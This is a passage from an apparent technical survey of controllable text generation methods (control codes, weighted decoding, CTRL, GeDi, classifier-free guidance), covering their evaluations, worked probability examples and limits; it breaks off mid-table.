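In some of the printed examples, with the setting on impersonal, the network generated sentences saying that "the storyline had me laughing out loud" and that the end of a film "just let me down". Both describe what the writer felt, but the rule would count them as successes because neither sentence contains "I" or "my".

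A sentence can also satisfy several rules and still be worthless. One request was for a negative, personal, descriptive sentence of 11 to 20 words with no particular theme. The network generated a sentence calling the film "full of stupid stupid and stupid stupid stupid stupid stupid". It has 19 words, includes "I", contains no theme word and is about 40% adjectives. Ficler and Goldberg did not measure the fluency of the generated sentences, so their scores would not reflect this problem.

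One remedy is to score the output with something other than the labelling rule. In *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) also used countable features, such as the frequency of pronouns and prepositions, as their settings. They set these features to values typical of another style, and a style classifier assigned the resulting sentences to the intended style 84% of the time. This tests whether the countable features together produce a style, which a pronoun count cannot test.

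A classifier may not be independent of the systems it judges, though. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) scored systems with a classifier trained on the same data as they were, and found no correlation between these scores and human judgements on Amazon reviews. The systems produced negative reviews of products that people in the training data mostly praised, and the classifier was unreliable on such texts. Lorandi and Belz warn that training a classifier on a single dataset amplifies its bias.

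Bing and Shao (2026) describe an extreme case in *The Illusion of Control*. Their system represents the requested attributes as a list of numbers, and small built-in classifiers predict the attributes from that list. To fill a request, the system can search for numbers that these classifiers label with the requested attributes. Control looked excellent when measured by the built-in classifiers, but separate classifiers applied to the finished restaurant reviews found the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, where chance is about 42.5%. The text was often repetitive or not about restaurants.

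The same problem arises with instruction-tuned models when developers use rules both as a training reward and as a test. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, examined a popular test with 25 kinds of rule-checked instruction, on which many models scored above 80%. On 58 new kinds, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. Rewarding one small model for following such instructions raised its score on the familiar test from 81.1 to 92.2 and on the new one from 25.5 to 44.6. The skill carried over in part, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

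In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), the reward includes the main task. Most of the reward depends on whether each section of a document covers the required content, as judged by a second language model. But the benchmark and the reward share a scoring function, so a gain on the benchmark alone would prove little. Better evidence comes from a separate, expert-written test, where scores fell after training on the rules of Pyatkin and colleagues but not after training with *LIFT*'s reward.

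### What human judges could tell apart

Ficler and Goldberg could not score the professional and sentiment settings with rules, so they used paid online judges. For the professional setting, five judges read each of 1,000 pairs of generated sentences, one with each value, and chose which came from a professional critic. The majority was right for 72.1% of the pairs.

For sentiment, the judges said which reviewer in each pair liked the film more, with 300 pairs per comparison. The majority chose correctly in 86.3% of positive–negative pairs, 69.7% of negative–neutral pairs and 63% of positive–neutral pairs.

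Guessing would give 50%, so these figures are likely to include some correct guesses. If the majority guessed whenever it didn't recognise the difference, it recognised professional style in 44% of pairs, the contrast between positive and negative in 73%, and the contrast between positive and neutral in only 26%.

The 100% for personal voice came from a word search, while the 72.1% for professional style came from human judges, who weren't asked which sentences sounded personal. The figures therefore don't show that the network controls personal voice better than professional style.

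Flipping the "professional" setting raised perplexity more than flipping sentiment did, but the judges recognised sentiment more easily. This may be because critics and ordinary reviewers differ slightly in many word choices. Those differences add up in a perplexity score, but a reader of one sentence may miss them. Sentiment can depend on a single word such as "boring".

Some failures seem to come from the training labels. The network produced "Looking forward to the trailer." when set to professional style and "An insult to the audience's intelligence." when set to colloquial style. Critics do write lines like the first and amateurs do write lines like the second, and the labels didn't mark these lines as untypical.

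### A combination missing from training

With six settings, some combinations are bound to be rare or absent in the training data. To test how the network handles a missing combination, Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, then retrained it. The remaining data still included 336,567 sentences about plots and 477,738 personal ones.

When they asked for the combination missing from the training data, every output contained "I" or "my", and 82.4% counted as being about the plot. That compares with 97.8% when the training data included the combination.

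The task was hard because the remaining training data was evidence against the combination. After the removal, no sentence with "I" or "my" had plot as its main theme. The network still combined them most of the time, which is good evidence that it had learned the settings partly independently. But three of the four outputs Ficler and Goldberg print also mention the acting or a performance, as in "the acting and script were amazing", so the network may have been drifting towards a theme it had seen with "I".

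This is one combination of two settings, and a word search can check both. Later studies tested many more combinations and found losses of varying size. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) used four collections of reviews with two to four attributes each. It scored the outputs with classifiers and averaged the scores over the attributes. The results for control codes like those of CTRL were as follows.

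| Combinations left out of training | Accuracy on seen combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| Half, chosen to differ most from the rest | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| As many as possible | 77.9% | 65.9% |

Ficler and Goldberg's loss, averaged in the same way over its two settings, would be 7.7 points, about twice the 3.8 points in the first row. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, perplexity was practically the same for seen and unseen combinations. A user who requested an unseen combination would therefore get the wrong attributes more often, with no drop in fluency as a warning.

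Codes can even make a model worse at handling combinations it did not see in training. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested dialogue systems that received an emotion and a dialogue act, such as a question or a request. With control codes, accuracy on the dialogue act fell from 43.2% for seen combinations to 33.5% for unseen ones. An ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than the model with codes on seen combinations but better on unseen ones. *Seen to Unseen* attributes this to the codes overfitting to the combinations in training.

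The loss is smaller in some newer systems, but it remains. Bing and Shao replaced their failed search with a small network that estimates the average list of numbers for each combination of attributes. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, separate classifiers found the right attributes 81.7% of the time for combinations in the training data and 76.1% of the time for one that was missing. When half the combinations were missing, the classifiers found the right attributes 69.5% of the time for the missing ones. But much of the high score may come from the newer model. With the older GPT-2 Medium, their method reached 61.5% on the missing combination, while plain control codes reached 68.3%.

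## Four style settings for a chatbot

Unlike the film-review sentences, which stood alone, a chatbot's reply has to fit what the other person just said and what the chatbot said earlier. See and colleagues tested four settings of a chatbot: how much it repeats itself, how rare its words are, how closely its reply relates to the partner's last turn, and how often it asks a question. They tried both conditional training and weighted decoding on each setting.

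The chatbot was an LSTM, trained first on 2.5 million Twitter messages with replies and then on PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 conversations. In these conversations, paid workers got to know each other while playing characters described in a few lines, such as "I'm left handed". The chatbot received a character description and the conversation so far. It generated its reply with beam search, which kept the 20 most probable partial replies at each step and returned the finished reply with the best score.

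### The two methods

For a reply y of T words, given the input x and a code z, conditional training reduces

loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary training loss with z added. For continuous attributes, such as word rarity, See and colleagues divided the scale into ranges and used z to indicate the range.

In weighted decoding, when beam search extends a partial reply by a candidate word w, the new score is

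new score = old score + log P(w | x, reply so far) + Σᵢ λᵢ × fᵢ(w)

Each feature fᵢ measures a property of the word in its context and has a weight λᵢ. Adding λᵢfᵢ to a word's log-probability multiplies its probability by e^(λᵢfᵢ). If a feature equals 1 for any word that would complete a repeated word pair, a weight of −3.5 multiplies the probability of such words by about 0.03. The researcher sets the weight by hand rather than using Bayes' rule to derive this factor from data, so the factor can be far too strong.

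### A question rate for a whole conversation

Most earlier systems took a separate code for each sentence. See and colleagues set the share of questions once for a whole conversation, and the network determined which replies would be questions. The code ranged from 0 to 10, and a value of 7 meant that 70% of replies should contain a question mark. To train the network, they randomly assigned replies to eleven equal groups, each with the matching share of questions, and used the group number as the code.

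Bayes' rule shows why this lets the network ask questions more often after some remarks than after others. Within a group, the odds of a question after a remark are the ordinary odds times a constant. People in PersonaChat asked a question in 28.8% of their replies, or odds of 0.40 to 1. In group 7 the odds are 2.33 to 1, so the constant is about 5.8. After a remark that people follow with a question 10% of the time, a network that had learned the code perfectly would ask one 39% of the time. After a remark that people follow with a question half the time, it would ask one 85% of the time.

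Moving the code from 0 to 10 raised the share of replies with a question from 1.40% to 97.72%. Weighted decoding was clumsier because it could only raise or lower the scores of question words and the question mark. A positive weight could produce "What???????", and a negative one also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

The chatbot's search for words could still override the code. When See and colleagues penalized word pairs from the chatbot's earlier turns, the top setting produced questions only 79.67% of the time. Questions often reuse pairs such as "do you" and "what is", so each question made the next one harder to form. When the researchers instead used the penalty only to rank finished candidates, the rate rose to 99.54%, but the repetition of word pairs across turns also rose, from 1.3% to 7.6%.

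Even without a code, the question rate depended heavily on the search method. With beam search, 80.9% of the original network's replies contained questions, compared with only 6.5% when it took the most probable word at each step. With beam search and the repetition penalties, the rate was 50.0%. A code's measured effect therefore depends on the whole system, and a developer who changes the search method needs to measure the effect again.

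### Rare words by code and by weight

Chatbots of this period often gave bland answers such as "I like all kinds of music". To make the replies more specific, See and colleagues controlled how rare the words were, using a score called normalised inverse document frequency (NIDF). If a collection has R replies and c of them contain the word w, then

IDF(w) = log(R / c)

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

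The lowest and highest values are those found across the vocabulary, so the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1. For example, if the most common word occurs in half of 100,000 replies and the rarest occurs in only one, a word that occurs in 1,000 replies scores 0.36. A reply's specificity is the average score of its words.

See and colleagues print the following replies to a partner who says they are studying law.

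| Method | Setting | NIDF | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −5 | 0.6% | Oh |
| Weight | 0 | 17.1% | That sounds like a lot of fun! |
| Weight | 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, then a question about how long the partner has studied |
| Weight | 7 | 38.5% | I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test |
| Weight | 10 | 71.9% | Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi … |
| Code | 0 | 16.8% | Sounds like you are a great person! |
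| Code | 4 | 18.4% | That sounds like a lot of fun |
| Code | 8 | 24.4% | That sounds like a rewarding career! |

The codes gave sensible replies over a narrower range than the weights, which produced nonsense when set high. The formula shows why. With a weight of 4, a word with an NIDF of 0.5 gains a factor of about 5 over a word with an NIDF of 0.1. With a weight of 10, the factor is 55, which puts many words that don't fit ahead of words that do. A code, by contrast, can only represent a range that occurred in the human-written training replies.

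The same pattern held over the whole validation set. Average NIDF ranged from 0.148 to 0.246 across the code settings tested with raters, and from 0.111 to 0.404 across the weights. The human replies averaged 0.212, so either method could match that average.

Raising the code from 0 to 9 also cut the share of replies with a question from 48.8% to 8.5%, a side effect that the weights mostly avoided. Questions consist largely of common words, so the training replies with rare words were presumably mostly statements, and the network learned that pattern too. A weight of 4 gave about the same word rarity as code 7, but 45.5% of replies contained a question with the weight, compared with 16.5% with the code.

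*DIAL* (2026) describes a way to combine the two approaches in current models. The method compares a model's word probabilities with and without a written instruction, strengthens or weakens the difference by a chosen amount, and trains a small add-on to reproduce the result. As the setting rose from 0.5 to 2, expression of the requested concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2. Stating the desired level in the prompt gave less precise control. Training covered settings only up to 2 because the strengthened probabilities produced less coherent text above that, so the trade-off between stronger control and coherence remains.

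### What the codes failed to learn

See and colleagues measured relatedness by averaging the word vectors in the partner's last turn and in the reply, then computing the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A cosine near 1 means the words are close in meaning, and a cosine near 0 means they are unrelated. The team trained a code on ranges of this score, but the network learned only a very weak connection between the code and the reply.

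Weighted decoding could make the chatbot's replies more related to the user's message. Across the validation set, a weight of 5 raised the average cosine similarity from 0.14 to 0.44. When asked "Do you go get coffee often", the chatbot answered "I do, usually at starbucks" with a weight of 5, but produced a list of drinks with a weight of 11. Raters found the chatbot no more engaging with any of the relatedness weights than without relatedness control, and a weight of 5 lowered its score for making sense from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4.

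See and colleagues conclude that a code can capture simple attributes of the output, such as a question mark, but not relations between input and output. This is plausible, because a question code can make "what" and "?" more likely in almost any context, while the words a relatedness code should make more likely depend on the input. A high value should make "espresso" more likely after a remark about coffee, but different words more likely after a remark about a death. The network must compare the two turns before it can use the code.

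The evidence for the general claim is thin, though, because it comes mainly from one relation in one small network. The label may also partly explain the result. Without any relatedness weight, the chatbot answered the coffee question directly, with "I do, when I am not playing the piano", yet that reply's cosine is −0.02. Training on such labels does little to teach a network to connect the code with staying on topic. Researchers later trained codes for a similar relation, how closely a reply keeps to a given document.

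Repetition also depends on the input, which includes the chatbot's own earlier turns. See and colleagues blame the data, which contained too few repetitive replies for the network to learn a code for repetition. People repeated 4.7% of their word pairs from earlier turns, while the chatbot with beam search repeated 46.9%. A code barely helps to predict the words when nearly every training reply has the same value, as in the earlier example where 95% of texts were formal.

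A penalty during decoding needs no examples, and a weight of −3.5 cut the repetition to 0.75%. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) moved the penalty into training. Ordinary training only raises the probability of what people wrote, so the paper added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted output. The resulting models repeated themselves less and used more rare words. This suggests that networks can learn to avoid repetition if training penalizes it directly, even though training a style code on human conversations was not enough.

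### What raters preferred

More than 100 paid raters tested each of 28 versions of the chatbot. A rater chatted for six turns and then answered questions about the conversation, most on a scale from 1 to 4. The scores below are adjusted for how strict or lenient each rater was, and each has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1.

| Version | Engaging | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense | Human-like |
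|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no control | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Repetition penalties only | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Penalties and question code 7 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| Penalties and rare-word code 7 | 2.91 | 2.81 | 3.43 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| Penalties and rare-word weight 4 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Penalties and rare-word weight 8 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 | 1.80 |
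| Human partner | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition accounts for 0.53 of the 0.70 points by which the most engaging version beat plain beam search.

That version asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, more than twice the human rate. But the evidence for this rate is weak. Versions that asked questions 2%, 17%, 49% and 80% of the time all scored between 2.84 and 2.88 for engagement, so the peak is only about one standard deviation higher. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate. Engagement dropped only at 99.5%, to 2.74, and even then just 11.9% of raters said the chatbot asked too many questions. The task was to get to know a stranger, and See and colleagues note that people may tolerate constant questions less in real life.

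Another version had stricter repetition penalties and no control of questions, rarity or relatedness. It scored 2.97 for engagement, 3.70 for making sense and 2.62 for seeming human. See and colleagues discovered this version only after building the others on the weaker penalties. The ratings therefore don't show that the question code or rarer words achieved more than stricter penalties would have.

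The side-by-side comparisons of how interesting the chatbot was gave clearer results for rare words. The version with a rare-word weight of 6 beat the one with only repetition penalties 84.1% of the time, a weight of 4 won 75.5% of the time, and code 7 won 56.2% of the time. With about 300 judgements per comparison, all three results differ significantly from 50%, though the result for code 7 is only just significant.

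The winning version, with a weight of 6, also scored lower on fluency (3.34) and sense (3.41) than the penalties alone (3.53 and 3.58). Word rarity alone can't explain why weight 4 did so much better than code 7, since their words were about equally rare. One possible reason is that code 7 produced questions much less often.

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) showed the original chat logs to new raters, again in pairs. Weston and Roller had also worked on the first study. Raters said which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. They chose the rare-word version over the repetition-controlled version in 66% of pairs, and the question version over the repetition-controlled version in 58%. They also chose the rare-word version over the question version in 59% of pairs, although the question version had scored slightly higher on the four-point scale. In chats with itself,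 the question version opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting, a weakness that is hard to notice in a single conversation.

### From four settings to two hundred styles

In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) tried the same idea with 217 styles, such as "curious", "anxious" and "rustic", and a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on conversations whose writers had been assigned a style, used it to label four ordinary dialogue collections, and trained the chatbot with the style's name at the end of its input. The labels were noisy. On human-written test conversations, the classifier identified the assigned style only 13.0% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for guessing.

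They also compared these codes with PPLM, a method that steers an existing model during generation. Before each word, it repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values to raise a style classifier's score. With two sentiments, PPLM nearly matched the codes, scoring 76.7% to their 82.2%. With 217 styles, it scored 1.7% to their 7.1% and took 46 seconds per reply, compared with 1.7 seconds for the codes. PPLM needed fewer resources to set up with two classes, but it did not scale to many styles.

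When the models generated replies more freely and every style was requested equally often, a classifier recognised the requested style in 11.7% to 14.0% of the coded replies. That is about its hit rate on human text, but the same classifier supplied the training labels, so the test is not independent. Human raters provide better evidence. After chatting with a model, they had to pick its style from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 34.9% and 41.3% of the time for two models with codes, and 18.2% and 14.2% for models without them.

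These results come from ten of the most common styles, so the rest probably work less well. Smith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between how common a style was in training and how often the output matched it. The styles also overlap. When the partner asked where the chatbot would like to go, it chose Hawaii and expressed worry about affording the trip under both "anxious" and "envious".

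One of the two models was trained with the code in only 75% of its examples, so it could also write normally without a code. Sennrich and colleagues had similarly left out half of their politeness tags. Turning the code on lowered the model's score for seeming human from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5, but did not significantly change its scores for relevance, empathy or engagement.

Smith and colleagues also tested a classifier that picks the style. This model's perplexity on human-written replies was 10.15 without a code and 9.49 with an oracle code taken from the reply itself. When the classifier predicted the code from the previous turn alone, perplexity rose to 11.14. The classifier was right only 2.1% of the time, so it usually steered the model toward the wrong style. A style code helps when the desired style is known, but the previous turn is a poor guide to that style.

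### Asking a current model for a rate

See and colleagues' question code controlled how often the chatbot asked questions over many replies. Instruction-tuned models are bad at following a frequency stated in words. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose one answer with a probability of 70% and another with 30%. It gave the first answer in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the correct percentages.

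Instruction tuning seems to move a model's output further from the requested distribution. In the open model OLMo-2, the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.24 before instruction tuning to 0.44 after its last stage. In another model family, further training on text without instructions did not increase it.

A model may keep to a requested rate more easily in a conversation than in separate calls because its earlier choices are in the context. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found that models asked to answer "1" 49% of the time almost always answered "0". When a model made several choices in one output, the average came much closer to the requested rate because later choices compensated for earlier ones. The results were still too regular. With ten choices and a requested rate of 15%, most models usually gave exactly one "1". Neither study tested questions in a real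 conversation, so they don't show how well a current chatbot would follow the instruction "ask a question in a third of your replies".

Training can correct much of this error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, rewarded a small model for answers it had given too rarely and penalised those it had given too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. The best method without training removed only 19% of the overall error. See and colleagues likewise controlled how often their chatbot asked questions by training it on groups of examples with the right proportions of questions.

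Without such training, how often a chatbot asks questions mostly reflects its developer's choices. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that seven current models asked for clarification on at most 9% of requests with vague intent, and that larger models were not consistently better. Prompting made a model ask more often, but its questions recovered the missing information much less efficiently than those of models trained to ask.

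A chatbot can also ask more questions than its written instructions allow. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers told an AI interviewer to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with a question had two or more. Participants often answered the first and ignored the rest.

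## Genre codes in CTRL and their amplification in GeDi

While each of the chatbot's codes sets one property of a reply, the codes in CTRL, Salesforce's 2019 model, mostly name a text's source. Texts from one source tend to share a vocabulary, tone and layout, so a single code can control all three without anyone having to define them. The code also brings in the source's usual topics, whether or not the user wants them.

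CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters and was the largest publicly released language model of its day. Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, news, Amazon reviews, posts from 45 Reddit sections, and question-answer pairs. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each one with the code for its source, so even a sequence from the middle of a book began with the code for books. Finer codes, such as a review's star rating, appeared only at their original place in the text, often the start of a document, so later sequences from a long document usually lacked them.

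### One prompt under two codes

The paper's main evidence is a set of samples. Given the words "A knife" and the code "Horror", CTRL generated "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front", followed by a scream and a spider with tears in its eyes. With the code "Reviews", it generated "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 and a buyer's remarks on cutting meat.

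Given the prompt "My neighbor is", the "Relationships" code led to a complaint about a jerk, and the "Legal" code led to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool. In each pair, the code changed the subject and form of the text as well as its style, so these codes would not give a user the same content in another tone.

Keskar and colleagues recommend always taking the most probable word, after dividing the scores of already-used words by about 1.2 to prevent repetition. This method involves no randomness, so if they made the samples this way, any difference between two continuations of the same prompt must come from the code.

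The samples show that the codes can work, but the paper doesn't report how often they do. Lorandi and Belz measured their success rate in 2026.

### Ratings and invented web addresses

A second code can narrow the first. Given "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0, CTRL generated praise for a hair product that leaves hair "soft but not greasy", while a rating of 1.0 produced a review calling a purchase "a complete waste of money". The rating is ordinary text, and CTRL can also generate one when the prompt doesn't include it, as it did in the knife review.

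Many of the web documents in CTRL's training data began with their web address, and CTRL learned how addresses relate to the text below them. A user can therefore prompt CTRL with an invented address. Keskar and colleagues invented CNN addresses ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

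Other parts of the address also affected what CTRL wrote. With "star-spotted" in a CNN address, it wrote about astronomy, but with the same words in an entertainment site's address, it wrote about an actress seen in Manhattan. An interview with George Clooney was about his acting career when the address contained "style" and about the Trump administration when it contained "politics".

The address controls what kind of article appears, not whether it is true. The invented date in the first example was 20 September 2007, when Blair had been out of office for almost three months. (Researchers later put web addresses in front of training texts for a different purpose, to improve pretraining itself.)

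### Tracing a text back to its code

A model that gives the probability of a text for each code can also run in the other direction. By Bayes' rule,

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) × p(c)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Keskar and colleagues used this to rank the sources that a given text most resembles. They set p(c) to the same value for every source, because the true shares of the training data favoured the large sources too heavily. The ranking then depends only on how probable the text is under each code.

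CTRL matched the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet most closely to Project Gutenberg, and a sentence about being sued by a landlord to Reddit's legal advice section. But the method is sensitive to tiny changes. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were the Reddit sections for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Removing the full stop changed these to the sections for simple explanations, science and unpopular opinions.

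A likely reason is that a full stop is one more token, so adding it multiplies p(x|c) in the formula by the probability of a full stop at that point under each code. Suppose two sources are equally likely up to the word "lie", but one ends the sentence there 30% of the time and the other 5%. The full stop then makes the first source six times as likely as the second, which can be enough to decide the order when the text is short.

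Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking does not measure truth. Opposite claims often had the same sources, since people argue about them in the same places. The paper gives examples of these rankings but no accuracy figure.

### From ranking sources to choosing words

Running the same calculation before every word can steer a different model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) did this with two codes at a time, the desired one (c) and its opposite (c′). The paper shares three authors with CTRL.

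A small model trained with both codes serves as the guide. For each possible next word, it computes the probability that the text so far, including that word, belongs to the desired code:

P(c | text) = P(c) × P(text | c) / [P(c) × P(text | c) + P(c′) × P(text | c′)]

A larger model without codes supplies its own probabilities, and the rule combines the two:

new P(w) ∝ P(w | earlier words) × P(c | earlier words, w)^ω

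With ω = 1, this is the ordinary Bayes' rule for adding a code. A higher ω amplifies the code's effect.

An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate word, or tens of thousands of times per step. The coded guide gives the probabilities of all words at once, so it needs only two runs per step, one with each code. In Krause and colleagues' test, the large model took 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 seconds with the guide, while PPLM took 3.116 seconds.

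Comparing two codes also removes much of what they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative code. Such words hardly change P(c | text), so the guide doesn't push the large model towards writing about films.

Krause and colleagues made three changes to the basic rule:

- They raised each text probability to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a learned number. This made the method more reliable for texts of different lengths.
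- They set ω to 30. If a word lowers the probability of the desired code from 50% to 45%, that multiplies its weight by (0.45/0.50)³⁰ ≈ 0.04 relative to a neutral word.
- They removed many of the remaining candidates. The filter keeps the words that most favour the desired code until they hold 20% of the new probability, plus any word for which P(c | text) is above 80%.

Because of the power α/t, a strength of 30 is less extreme than it looks. At the hundredth token, each token's evidence counts for only α/100 of its normal value, so the 30 is not comparable with the strengths of the methods below.

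### Book chapters with a film-review guide

Krause and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on positive and negative film reviews, then used it as a guide for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), which continued the openings of 50 book chapters. They trained some guides only to predict the next word and others with an added classification loss, which made those guides better at classifying texts but worse at predicting words.

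Paid raters scored how positive each continuation was and how much it read like a book, both from 1 to 5. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the positive code and the second for the negative one.

| System | Positivity | Difference | Like a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL without codes | 3.18 | – | 4.18 |
| GeDi, usual training | 3.85 / 1.85 | 2.00 | 4.11 / 3.62 |
| GeDi, added classification loss | 3.65 / 1.98 | 1.67 | 4.19 / 4.02 |
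| PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 0.91 | 4.14 / 3.96 |
| The second guide, writing by itself | 3.36 / 2.15 | 1.21 | 2.92 / 2.68 |
| CTRL | 2.86 / 2.90 | −0.04 | 3.81 / 3.64 |

The same small model controlled sentiment better when it guided another model than when it generated text directly. Raters found that more than 60% of the texts it generated directly resembled film reviews. When it was used as a guide, with the same training, the share was 2% for positive sentiment and 7% for negative.

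CTRL's rating codes had worked in the printed samples, which had no prompt, but they had no measurable effect on sentiment here because each prompt contained at least 150 characters from a book. The codes were those for Amazon reviews with one or five stars, and about 30% of the continuations turned into something like an Amazon review. Krause and colleagues also tried combining the code for books with a rating, which was closer to the task. The positive and negative versions were then usually identical for several sentences.

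Each average in the table is based on about 100 ratings, so small differences mean little. But GeDi's lead over PPLM is large, roughly twice the difference between the two codes.

### What GeDi cost in quality

In two further tests, raters scored linguistic quality from 1 to 4. With a guide trained to recognise toxic comments, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44. With a guide for news topics, relevance to business rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5, but quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21. For science, sports and world news, quality fell by only 0.05.

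Krause and colleagues chose the guidance strength by looking at samples and a classifier's scores, then used the same strength almost everywhere, so these averages show little about how quality changes with strength. As a side effect, the toxicity guide at first produced very short texts that broke off mid-sentence. The researchers suspect this happened because a text can't count as safely non-toxic until it is finished, which rewards ending early. They fixed the problem by having the guide assume from the start that the text was probably harmless.

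In the book test, the guide with the usual training had the strongest effect on sentiment, but its negative texts read less like books. One printed example starts with a woman making coffee, moves on to a page about melted cheese and garbage, and ends as a review with a rating of 0.

GeDi also needs a trained guide for each kind of control, a drawback that *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes for this family of methods. *DExperts* (2021) also needs trained helpers, since it raises the probability of words that one small model rates as likely and lowers the probability of those that an opposite model rates as likely. With helpers the same size as GeDi's guide, it took 0.240 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.276 seconds for GeDi.

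### Guidance without a second model

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, avoided the extra training. They adapted a method from image generation that runs one model twice, once with the prompt c and once without it. The rule starts from the log-probability without the prompt and moves γ times the distance towards the one with it:

log new P(w) = log P(w) + γ × [log P(w | c) − log P(w)] + constant

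Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the output. Without the logarithms, the rule is

new P(w) ∝ P(w | c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1)

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at γ = 1 the model behaves normally. Above 1, the rule exaggerates the prompt's effect. Instead of leaving the prompt out of the second run, a user can supply a "negative prompt" that describes what to avoid.

The most relevant experiment used GPT4All-J, a small chatbot of the time that often ignored style instructions. Sanchez and colleagues combined 25 instructions, such as one to write a sad response, with 46 questions, and used the chatbot's default instruction as the negative prompt. When asked to be enthusiastic about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the ordinary chatbot gave a dry summary. At a strength of 5, the instruction affected the claims as well as the tone. The response began "Oh my goodness! What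 a scandal!" and described the company as "essentially hacking people's brains".

People then compared answers with and without guidance. At a strength of 3, they judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time and was more relevant to the question 52% of the time, which is about chance. At strengths of 4 and above, relevance declined. The 611 votes covered six strengths, or about 100 each if evenly spread, so the best strength could easily be 2 or 4 rather than 3.

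The losses are clearer in programming, where tests can check the answer. A small code model solved 11.0% of problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a guidance strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 2. With 100 attempts, it solved 22.0% without guidance and 17.6% at a strength of 2. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer words, so repeated attempts become more alike and miss some rare correct solutions.

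### The film example at a strength of 3

The earlier example with "The film was" shows how amplification affects one word choice. Formal and informal texts are again equally likely. The fourth column is the word's probability under the formal code divided by the sum of its probabilities under the formal and informal codes, for example 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) for "excellent".

| Next word | Unguided | Formal code | P(formal given the word) | Strength 3 |
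|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| awesome | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| all other words | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

For classifier-free guidance, the new weight of "excellent" is 0.30³ / 0.20² = 0.675. The weight of "awesome" is 0.0056, and the weight of the other words is 0.65. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.331, gives the last column.

With ω = 3 and without the length adjustment or the filter, GeDi's basic rule gives "excellent" a weight of 0.20 × 0.75³ = 0.084. The other two weights are 0.0007 and 0.081. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives exactly the same result.

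The rules agree because the unguided model here is an equal mixture of the two codes. Its probability for any word is half the formal one plus half the informal one, so

P(formal | w) = ½ × P(w | formal) / P(w)

Substituting this into GeDi's rule gives, up to a constant, P(w) × [P(w | formal) / P(w)]^ω. This equals P(w | formal)^ω / P(w)^(ω−1), which is the rule for classifier-free guidance. The same result holds for any other mixture, provided the guide uses the same proportions.

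### When the rules part

The agreement ends when the unguided model differs from the mixture the guide assumes. Suppose earlier sentences have made formal wording 95% likely, while GeDi's guide still treats the codes as equally likely. The unguided probabilities are then 0.29, 0.06 and 0.65. At a strength of 3, the rules give the following results.

| Next word | Formal: classifier-free | Formal: GeDi | Informal: classifier-free | Informal: GeDi |
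|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
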